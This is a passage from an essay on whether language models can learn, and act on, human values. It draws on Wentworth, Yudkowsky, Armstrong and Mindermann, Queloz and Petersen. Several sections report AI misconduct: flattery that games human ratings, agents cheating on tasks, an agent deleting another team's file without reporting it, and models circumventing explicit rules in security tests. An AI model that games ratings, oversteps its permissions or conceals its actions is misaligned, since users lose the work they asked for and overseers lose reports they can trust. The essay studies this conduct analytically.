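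If engineers trained such a simulation to give the same answers as a wise adviser, it could succeed by tracking the vibrations in the air of her office, without identifying her opinions. Tracking the vibrations would give the same answers as identifying her opinions until she left the room.

The simulation would also contain a forest without identifying any trees. Yet many neural networks that learn by prediction have something inside them that responds to trees, such as a single artificial neuron or a direction of the kind that probes look for. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. An oak's height and the shade it casts make a difference to someone standing a hundred metres away, but the exact positions of its molecules don't, because the random motion of the air drowns out their effects.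 A real network cannot keep track of every molecule, so it has to rely on such summaries, and Wentworth expects very different learners to arrive at the same ones.

Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. Some people would object that human values are a jumble of impulses that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He answers that trees are also a complicated product of evolution, and networks learn to recognise them anyway.

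He thought there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would form a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10 to 20% chance that later training on people's feedback would lead a system to act on that representation. He put the chance of both happening at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Most of his doubt was therefore about whether a system would act on what it had learned about human values, though these numbers are one researcher's guesses.

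Evidence on the first step has grown since 2020. Researchers using probes have found moral directions in models before any post-training, much as Wentworth's argument would predict, although the directions depended a good deal on the sentences used to find them. But a direction for cruelty or loyalty captures much less than a representation of what people value overall. Wentworth doubted whether researchers would recognise that representation if they found it, because they do not know what kind of object to look for. It might be a ranking of outcomes, a set of rules or something less orderly.

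### Pigs, snow and branching patterns

Wentworth later said that readers had missed the distinction between values and the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He raised his estimate that these things are natural abstractions to at least 85%, but he is much less sure that values are, because cultures agree far more about what a tree is than about what is good. He also said that the original 70% had referred to the things people care about, although the essay gives that figure for a representation of values.

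A model could probably learn what pigs, pain and promises are from almost any large corpus, even one that recorded ethics poorly, but the weight it gave to each would depend much more on who had written the text. People in almost any country could agree on which animals in a field are pigs, but they would disagree about whether anyone may eat them. Test results for current models fit this pattern. Even small models could list most of the considerations that philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma, but studies disagree on whether larger models come closer to weighing them as people do.

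Wentworth uses snow as an example of a natural concept that people can lack. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but if they moved somewhere snowy they would soon recognise it as a distinct thing. Similarly, gaps in the record might leave a model without the concept of some unwritten courtesy, but it could still pick the concept up quickly from a few good examples.

Disagreement between cultures would not stop a good predictor from learning what each of them values, just as a botanist can learn the different branching patterns of oaks and pines. But there may be no single set of human values to find, just as there is no single branching pattern for all trees. A system that understood people very well might contain thousands of sets of values, one for each group or person it could predict. Someone would still have to choose which ones it should act on, or decide how to combine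 them.

### Many concepts fit the same examples

Developers could try to indicate the right values by labelling examples of good and bad conduct. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, argues that examples can never do this alone. He retells a story, which he could not trace to a source, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network classified 100 new photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. All the tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the empty forest photographs from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

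The problem is general. Suppose five yes-or-no features describe an act, such as whether it causes pain and whether the other person agreed. That makes 2⁵ = 32 kinds of act, and 2³² (more than four billion) ways of sorting them into right and wrong. If a teacher labels 20 kinds, there are still 2¹² = 4,096 ways to sort the other 12. Each unlabelled kind is right in exactly half of these and wrong in the other half, so the labels alone give no guidance about it. The learner's answer depends on which patterns it favours to begin with.

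Yudkowsky applies this to Hibbard's smiles. A few photographs of smiling people fit both the concept "human smile" and a concept that also includes microscopic smiley faces. Yudkowsky says people reject the second concept at once by drawing on everything else they value, none of which is in the photographs. Even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be safe as a goal, because a powerful machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

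Natural abstractions offer a partial answer. A model that has learned to predict text does not treat all four billion sortings as equally likely, because it already has concepts to draw on. Suppose it has 1,000 candidates for what the teacher means. If each well-chosen label rules out half of those that remain, ten labels are enough to identify one, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Understanding the world better therefore makes values easier to learn, but only if the right concept is among the candidates and the labels separate it from similar ones. For example, "wrong" and "what most people would call wrong" would give the same label in almost every case.

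New technology creates cases where one such concept applies and another doesn't. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a long legal dispute. He argues that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether withdrawing it was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, still breathing but with a badly damaged brain, so the considerations that matter in her case never affected the labels. His argument is convincing for labelled pictures but less so for Greek literature, which contains arguments about death, mercy and duty that a good enough reasoner might extend to cases like hers.

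### The dieter and the cake

A system could also ignore labels and learn what people value from what they choose. Suppose a woman never buys cake at the supermarket but eats it at night whenever there is some in the house. Most people would say that she wants to avoid cake and sometimes gives in to temptation, but her behaviour alone could be explained in other ways.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, set out this problem formally. They write π for a person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. A planner p is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and weaknesses. A planner and a reward function explain her behaviour if:

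p(R) = π

Many pairs satisfy this equation. The table applies their formal pairs to the woman and the cake.

| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | To avoid cake everywhere | Does what she wants in the shop, but at night eats any cake in the house |
| (−p, −R) | To buy and eat cake everywhere | Does the opposite of what she wants in the shop, and at night eats any cake in the house |
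| (p_g, R_π) | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the action with the highest reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Always picks the action with the lowest reward |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing, so every action gets 0 | Acts as she does whatever the rewards are |

The planner p_g is "greedy", meaning that it takes the most rewarding action available. A minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats every reward as its opposite. In the first row, the woman is a weak-willed dieter. In the second, she loves cake but cannot bring herself to buy any. In the third, she has no weaknesses, because she wants to do exactly what she does.

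All five pairs give exactly the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching the woman for longer would not help. This is a serious problem for the argument from prediction, since a system could predict everything she will do and still have no way to tell which row is correct.

Scientists usually choose the simplest of several competing explanations, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. The pairs in the last three rows are about as simple as an explanation can be, since each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. The pair in the second row is barely longer than the one in the first, because it only adds two minus signs. So Occam's razor cannot distinguish a person's values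 from their exact opposite.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the last three because it has to describe the person's irrationality in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include effects like this. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and a program's length also depends on the language it is written in, but the problem of the minus signs would remain in any ordinary programming language.

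A helper that chose the wrong row could do harm. If it thought the woman had no weaknesses, it might have a cake delivered every evening. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without further assumptions, no cautious choice avoids this risk. Whatever the helper does, its choice will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

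Choosing the first row would not settle how to help her either. If she is a weak-willed dieter, a machine that satisfied her wants as well as it could might lock the fridge. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formal framework does not yet include self-determination, so nothing in it would count against locking it.

### Does it help that people explain themselves?

Language models learn from what people write, including how they explain their own behaviour. The woman might post on a forum that she had been doing so well and hates herself for eating the cake. That seems to rule out every row except the first.

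Strictly speaking, what a person writes does not settle what she values. Writing a post is another piece of behaviour, and a suitable planner can produce it from any reward function. A woman who wanted nothing could type the same words. Adding text to the observations only makes π longer, and the same five kinds of explanation still fit.

But text also gives a model information that behaviour alone does not. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people regularly judge one another's wants and weaknesses, and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could work these out from observation alone. People constantly use these assumptions when they write. A friend who answers the midnight post with "We all have bad nights" is treating the cake as a lapse. To predict novels, advice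 columns and court judgments, a model has to learn when people call a choice a mistake and when they accept it as what someone really wanted.

The proof therefore does not rule out a model copying these assumptions from people who already have them. In practice, this makes it a much weaker objection to language models, which will describe the woman as a struggling dieter because most writers would. The proof is a stronger objection to a system that learned only from records of what people bought and ate.

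A model learns in this way how people separate values from mistakes, which they do inconsistently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. People are also bad at seeing their own biases, so the woman's account of herself may not be reliable.

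Another writer might say that she never cared about her weight until magazines told her to, and that the cake is the one thing she enjoys all day. The corpus contains both views of dieting. If most writers of a period equate being thin with being good, their shared error affects the judgement of which of her desires are values and which are mistakes. More observation would not easily correct this, because a model with this prejudice would count each slice of cake she eats as further evidence of weakness.

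### Training a system to act on what it knows

Even if a system had a good representation of human values after pretraining, developers would still have to get the system to use it. Wentworth hopes they could do this with ordinary feedback. People would rate the system's answers, and the system would learn to rely on its existing concept of human values because that is the easiest way to get good ratings.

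Ratings are an imperfect guide to what people value, because raters get tired, overlook errors and enjoy compliments. A system that learned these habits could earn higher ratings than one that learned only what people value. Wentworth therefore thinks the feedback has to be good enough to indicate human values, but not so good that the system learns how the ratings were produced.

Suppose a system that relied on a sound concept of good advice would match 90% of the ratings, while one that relied on a detailed picture of the raters, including their fondness for compliments, would match 97%. Over 20 ratings, the first would get about two wrong and the second about one, a small difference. Over 10,000 ratings, the first would get about 1,000 wrong and the second about 300, so training would strongly favour flattery.

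Wentworth admits that the right range may not exist, and thinks that most of the objectives people use would fall outside it. Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this would also favour systems that only appear to. He expects this to be the main way the plan would fail, even if no system tries to deceive anyone.

A system that understands the world better would have a better concept of human values, but it might be harder to teach it those values through human ratings. It would also understand its raters better and need fewer ratings to learn their habits. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

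### Understanding values without sharing them

A con artist may win his victims' trust because he understands exactly what they care about. In AI research, the orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Carlsmith's main worry is similarly that an advanced AI might not act on what it knows about human ethics.

Sotala describes someone with strongly psychopathic traits who believed, until a rather late age, that people cried when hurt only as a deliberate way to get sympathy. They did not understand that the pain was real until a partner was crying in their arms. Yet they had predicted other people well enough to be socially successful and even charismatic, although the theory behind those predictions was badly wrong. So a system that predicts people successfully may still not understand what they feel, let alone care.

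Sotala also passes on a reader's suggestion that values depend on needs. People probably accept animal rights more slowly because they enjoy meat. An AI that began with ordinary human views but did not eat might move much faster towards treating a cow's life as equal to a person's. Whether that would be a failure is debatable, but the AI's morality would differ from the one people had taught it.

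On the other side, Sotala quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argues that an AI would very probably act on human values if it were taught them consistently, through real interactions, as it grew to human-level intelligence. This is somewhat more plausible for language models than for the machines in Loosemore's stories, because language models have no separate component that holds a fixed goal, and post-training adjusts the same network that contains their knowledge of people. When Anthropic trained models to advise users on dilemmas, the models also became less likely to use blackmail in tests, which suggests that what a model learns about good conduct can affect what it does.

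It is difficult to tell from outside whether that has happened. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has an excellent hand at poker against Bob and decides to stay in. She may want his money and expect to win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. She acts the same way in both cases, though her goals are opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one could tell which goal she has by looking at how she reached the decision, but only by correctly identifying what the parts of her reasoning stand for. Similarly, an AI that gives honest answers may value honesty, or it may value good ratings and have worked out that honesty usually earns them.

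Tests of AI agents show that conduct can vary widely between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks (Gray Swan, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide, but they don't explain a gap this large. Moral knowledge seems to vary much less, though researchers tested it on a different set of models.

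The tracker measures conduct, not moral knowledge. In one example from the test, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The score would be the same whether the agent failed to notice that the file was in use, noticed but gave that no weight, or judged the deletion wrong and went ahead anyway.

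When rules are explicit, ignorance is a less likely explanation for breaking them. Britain's AI safety institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around them, sometimes by doing things the rules expressly prohibited (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). A low rate of cheating is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from concern for the other team or from training on similar tests. Asking the model beforehand whether it may delete the file would help, but a model that had learned what its testers wanted to hear would also give the right answer.

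## Can a model reason past gaps and errors in its moral data?

A system that always acted on its moral beliefs would still do harm if it had learned the wrong ones. This would be less of a worry if the system could find the mistakes in its training text itself. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a reason to hope for this in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, a 2024 episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show.

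Amodei argued that a model can be better than its data. He said that people on the internet often get sums wrong, but the pretrained version of Claude 3 Opus added 20-digit numbers with about 99.9% accuracy. One method of addition produces all the right answers, and learning it is simpler than learning to be right 90% of the time and wrong the other 10%. Amodei thought that something similar holds more widely, and described a "relatively simple web of truth" in which all true things connect and lies do not fit.

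Addition is a favourable case because people make many different mistakes when adding, while the right answers follow one rule. But a shared prejudice can also follow a rule. "A wife's earnings belong to her husband" is as simple as "A wife's earnings belong to her", so a preference for simple rules would not help a model choose between them. It would have to identify which one fits badly with other well-supported claims.

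### How connected truths repair one another

The philosopher Queloz (2025) examines Amodei's idea in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* In a systematic domain, Queloz writes, the truths are both consistent and coherent. Statements are consistent if they do not contradict one another, and coherent if they also support one another, so that accepting some gives a reason to accept others. For example, if New York is east of San Francisco, San Francisco must be west of New York. Consistency alone is easy to achieve, since anyone can remove a contradiction by adding an exception, as astronomers did when they kept adding small circles to Ptolemy's model of the planets.

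Queloz borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Seven statements describe it:

1. There is exactly one x.
2. It is not in the first row.
3. It is not in the third row.
4. It is not in the second column.
5. It is not in the third column.
6. It is not on a diagonal.
7. It is not in the right-hand square of the middle row.

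Suppose somebody deletes statement 5. Statements 1, 2 and 3 still place the x in the middle row, and statement 7 rules out the right-hand square of that row. A reader can therefore recover statement 5, that the x isn't in the third column. A reader could recover any one of statements 2 to 7 in the same way, but not statement 1, because the others don't rule out a second x.

Errors are harder to repair than gaps. Suppose somebody miscopies statement 6 as "It is on a diagonal". Only the centre square is both in the middle row and on a diagonal, but statement 4 rules out the centre, so the list must contain a mistake. Dropping the miscopied statement removes the contradiction, but so does dropping statement 2, 3 or 4. A system that trusted the miscopied statement would drop one of those true statements instead, and each choice puts the x in a different wrong square.

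Queloz argues that a system can give extra weight to sources it knows to be reliable. He compares it to a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a false story. The story is consistent, but it eventually conflicts with something the detective has established independently, and the detective can then reconsider everything else those witnesses said.

Language models can fill some gaps like this. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other, known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without worked examples or written reasoning. This is possible because a distance from London puts the city on a circle, a distance from Berlin narrows this to at most two places, and a distance from Madrid normally leaves one.

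### Why ethics may lack this kind of order

Queloz doubts that a model can do the same in ethics, and his reason is value pluralism. Pluralists hold that there are several basic values, such as honesty, kindness, liberty and equality, none of which is a version of another or of some master value such as happiness. They think these values can really conflict, even within one person, and that more time or better luck would not remove every conflict.

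They also deny that the values share a common measure. Nobody can convert an amount of honesty into an amount of kindness, and no rule such as "honesty always comes first" settles every case. If they are right, there is little reason to expect truths about values to fit together in a single system.

The lack of a common measure does not make every choice arbitrary. Queloz quotes the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that people can compare two things without a single scale. Someone can have good reasons to think kindness matters more than honesty in a particular case. But those reasons depend on the situation, so the right answer in one case may be weak evidence about the next.

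Wiggins and Williams defended a similar view in a 1978 essay. Scientists can reasonably hope to find a few principles from which everything else follows, because chemistry and physics study a level of reality that ordinary observation misses. Wiggins and Williams thought ethics has no such level. It consists of very different human concerns, many of them at odds with one another, and is not a subject "where very much is hidden".

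Wiggins and Williams therefore saw little sense in looking for the simplest theory that fits people's moral judgements. A physicist who draws a simple curve through measurements is trying to describe something that exists apart from those measurements. A moral theory, they thought, could only describe people's own moral outlook, which people can consult at any time. They accepted that this outlook might improve, but not because a theorist claimed to have found its hidden laws.

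Some philosophers think science is disorderly too. Nancy Cartwright describes it as a patchwork of models, each suited to its own subject. Queloz replies that all these models still describe one material world, and that people know many connected truths about it. He thinks values come from many traditions that history has jumbled together, much as MacIntyre thought, and he asks how such a process could have produced a tidy system.

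### When two moral truths conflict

A widower asks his brother whether his funeral speech was too long. It was, by about twenty minutes. The brother ought to say so because honesty matters, but he also ought not to because kindness matters.

If one atlas put Paris west of Prague and another put it east, a reader would trust both a little less, find out which was wrong and discard that claim. The brother has no reason to become less sure that honesty and kindness both matter, but he has to decide which matters more here. If he says the speech was lovely, he may still feel uneasy, and he may tell the truth months later when the widower plans to speak at another funeral. Queloz treats such regret, like apologies and attempts to make amends, as a sign that the overruled value had a real claim.

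The two statements about the brother do not strictly contradict each other, because each concerns only one value, just as a knife can be good for cutting bread and bad for turning screws. A contradiction would arise only if, all things considered, he both ought and ought not to tell the truth, and a pluralist can deny that. Queloz's argument therefore shows more convincingly that ethics lacks coherence than that it lacks consistency. Paris can be located from its distances to three known places, but a model could know that honesty matters, that kindness matters and a thousand similar truths, and still be unable to infer what the brother should say.

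Queloz also thinks filtering moral data for consistency can make it worse. He criticises a 2024 project in which Feng and colleagues extracted requirements from a language model and then removed inconsistent ones. Suppose 60 comments advise the brother to be honest, 40 advise him to be kind, and a filter keeps only the larger group. A model trained on the remaining comments would learn that he should be honest and that nothing counts against it. It would have no reason to suggest gentle words or waiting a week.

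This criticism does not apply to every filter. If the 40 comments had said that the speech was short, deleting them would have improved the data. A filter has to distinguish conflicts between values from mistakes, but both produce much the same kind of contradiction.

There is some evidence that models miss part of people's moral disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's on detailed, real dilemmas. The judgements matched where most people agreed. Where people disagreed strongly, the models did not reproduce the range of opinion and gave reasons from a narrower set of values. Prompting them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially, so they seem to have learned about the neglected values but not used them by default. The comparison does not show whether filtering caused the gap.

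Developers can also train a model to represent conflicts. Queloz discusses Kaleido, which Sorensen and colleagues built for this purpose. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido generates 100 considerations and drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones. It then scores the rest for relevance and for whether they support or oppose the act. Queloz thinks this could remind people of considerations they had overlooked. But GPT-4 generated the training data, so a high relevance score means roughly that GPT-4 would have been likely to output the consideration. If GPT-4 seldom output a consideration because writers leave it out, Kaleido would probably miss it too.

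*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) looks for coherent answers within the outlook of one type of person at a time, on the hypothesis that pretrained models have already learned the distinct values of many groups. This avoids merging a devout grandmother's views with those of her secular grandson. It could still hide conflicts among the grandmother's own values, which pluralists think are as real as conflicts between people.

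### Theories that leave no real conflict

Utilitarians and Kantians would say that the brother's conflict is only apparent. For a utilitarian, honesty and kindness matter because of their effects on well-being, so he could in principle calculate what to say. Kantians, who follow the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, often rely on the principle that people can only have obligations they are able to fulfil. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

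1. Suppose that the brother has an obligation to tell the truth and an obligation to spare the widower's feelings.
2. Then he has an obligation to do both.
3. If he has an obligation to do both, he is able to do both.
4. He is not able to do both.

One of the two obligations therefore can't have been real. A pluralist can reject the second step, because someone who makes two incompatible promises may have a duty to keep each one without having a further duty to keep both.

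If either theory were true, a model could use it to fill gaps. A utilitarian model that knew enough about grief and trust could work out what the brother should say without reading any verdicts about funerals. But it would first have to establish that utilitarianism was true, and the moral record does not clearly support either theory. Utilitarianism seems to allow framing an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot, and Kant held that it was wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Most people reject both conclusions, so a model that adopted either theory would have to treat many firm human judgements as errors.

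Queloz's question about how history could have produced a system does not decisively refute these theories. A utilitarian can reply that the order comes from the nature of suffering, however muddled people's ideas about it are. But Queloz points out that values could be real and still not form a system, a view he attributes to Sophie Grace Chappell, so moral realism alone does not give Amodei the web he needs.

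In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) offer another explanation for why ethical theories disagree. Moral problems differ in breadth, meaning how many people or other beings count, and in depth, meaning how much reasoning it takes to work out how they affect one another. An agent with limited resources has to trade one against the other. Ten people form 45 pairs who might affect each other, and a hundred people form 4,950, so a simple rule such as "never lie" can save a lot of reasoning. Kanwal and colleagues see the traditional ethical theories as efficient strategies for different kinds of problem, and conclude that aligning AI depends more on its capacity for moral reasoning than on copying human judgements.

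Some of the apparent disorder in ethics may come from people's limited ability to think cases through. But if pluralists are right that there is no common scale for weighing honesty against kindness, even a far more capable system would not find one.

### Could reasoning have caught a prejudice?

Queloz claims only that ethics is partly disordered, and moral beliefs that don't form one system can still support or undermine related ones. English law on married women's earnings shows how much reasoning between related beliefs can achieve. For centuries, the common law gave a wife's wages to her husband. The Married Women's Property Act of 1870 let wives keep what they earned, and a second act in 1882 extended this right to property in general.

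One defence of the old rule against married women owning property was that women could not manage money. Yet the same legal system let unmarried women and widows own property and run businesses. If the defence were true, a dressmaker who ran her own shop would have lost the ability to manage money when she married and regained it when her husband died. Nobody believed that marriage had this effect. A careful reader of the period's laws and trade directories could have seen that the defence rested on a false claim about women.

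The rule also involved special pleading, or making an exception for oneself without a good reason. People thought a man owned his wages because he had worked for them, but did not apply this reasoning to a wife who had worked for hers. Wealthy families also put their daughters' property into trusts that husbands could not control, so people who accepted the rule for other women could protect their own daughters from it.

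Consistency alone would not have shown how to fix this. Parliament could have removed the contradiction by also taking property away from widows and unmarried women, just as dropping any of four statements would have repaired the grid. But that would have required giving up the principle that people own what they earn and ignoring the widows who were running shops well. Letting wives keep their wages required people to give up much less of what they already believed.

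A determined defender could have added exceptions. Lawyers did say that husband and wife were one person in law, but they then had to explain why the husband always controlled the money. A prejudice is harder to expose when a society applies it evenly. If the law had barred all women from business, there would have been no competent widows to serve as counterexamples, and women's lack of experience would have seemed to confirm that they were unfit. Talkie's false beliefs about race supported one another in this way, so checking them for consistency might have found nothing wrong.

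Reasoning would also have left open whether married couples should share all their money or keep separate accounts. Couples who fully accept each other's equality still disagree about this. Sharing gives more weight to the family as a unit, while separate accounts give more weight to independence. A model that labelled either choice an error would be making the mistake Queloz warns about.

Reasoning also could not have replaced evidence from the people affected. In 1856, Barbara Leigh Smith and other campaigners petitioned Parliament to change the law, and complained that a poor woman might work all day and then have her husband take her pay and spend it on drink. A model trained only on what husbands had published might have spotted the contradiction about widows without learning how often husbands took their wives' pay. *AI Moral Enhancement* makes a related point about proposals for an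 AI that simply delivers correct moral answers. They tend to ignore how moral improvement has come about so far, through people arguing with one another with the help of information technology.

Current models are probably capable of the reasoning in this example. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* judges that the best of them are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. Alizadeh and colleagues' search for mutually supporting verdicts also brought a small model much closer to crowdworkers' everyday judgements, which suggests that those judgements support one another. It is much less clear that a model could use the same method to reject a prejudice most of its sources share.

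### Does learning a goal require ethics?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a different reason to think that reasoning might lead a machine to ethics. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Even the goal of making paperclips is too vague to program in full, because it leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world where nobody is left to use them. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal.

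This raises a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. If the machine changes its final goal for a reason, it is relying on some further standard, which then looks like its real goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen argues that the machine can escape the dilemma by filling in a vague goal so that its aims and beliefs cohere, because coherence is too formal to count as a goal itself. People seem to do this too. When Scrooge comes to value warm company over money, he appears to have learned something about what he wants.

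Petersen then extends coherence over time. He imagines a woman, Hortense, who never cares about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan, she might have to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent avoids this kind of conflict with itself by taking its future self's aims seriously.

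Software can copy itself, so a machine might see no sharp line between its future self and a successor. It would also count its human designers as predecessors whose purposes had shaped its goal, and it could guess that they wanted paperclips to hold paper. It would find no sharp line between the designers' goals and everybody else's either, so it would end up trying to make all these goals cohere. This process resembles reflective equilibrium, and Petersen thinks it is plausibly ethical reasoning.

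The argument is more convincing about the designers than about everyone else. Knowing why the designers wanted paperclips helps to settle what counts as one. But the lack of a sharp line between designers and strangers does not make them equivalent, so the machine might give strangers' goals very little weight. Petersen accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula might want to maximise suffering, and that a machine with a simple enough goal would have nothing to learn. He puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

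If pluralists are right, there may also be no single way to make everyone's goals cohere. Still, Petersen's starting point suits language models quite well, since nobody programs their values in full. A model trained to be honest and kind has to work out what honesty and kindness require, for example, at a funeral, and thinking about why people value them is a sensible way to do that.

### Decisions that a person has to make

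Suppose a model had overcome every gap in its data and could list everything that counts for and against a student's choosing a career in philosophy over one in consulting. Queloz thinks the student would still have to answer the question "What should I do?" Somebody else could tell her which option the considerations favour, but the question can also be the one she faces when she makes up her mind. Even if she resolved always to follow the model's advice, he argues, she would still have to decide whether to follow it now or later, and in what way. This part of his argument is not very strong, since the model could advise her on those questions too. It shows that she has to act, but not that she has to weigh the considerations herself.

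He has a better argument from what Chang calls hard choices. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par" even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. If the two careers were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in consulting would make it the better choice, but for many people it wouldn't. The student's choice then depends on what matters more to her, and she may only discover this by deciding. Pluralists expect choices like this to be common.

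Some philosophers have proposed tuning an AI adviser to each user's values. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, a commentary on Queloz's paper, argues that the personal nature of such decisions is a reason to make advisers the same for everyone instead. Queloz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, develops the point but replies that the disorder of ethics limits both kinds of adviser. A personalised adviser that learned from the student's past choices might recommend what she would have wanted two years ago. A general one would have to weigh salary against curiosity whenever it recommended a career, and no weighting would suit everyone.

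These limits apply mainly to choices that are the person's own to make. The student can reasonably decide that curiosity matters more to her than money. A husband in 1860 could not justify taking his wife's wages by saying that his comfort mattered more to him than her independence.
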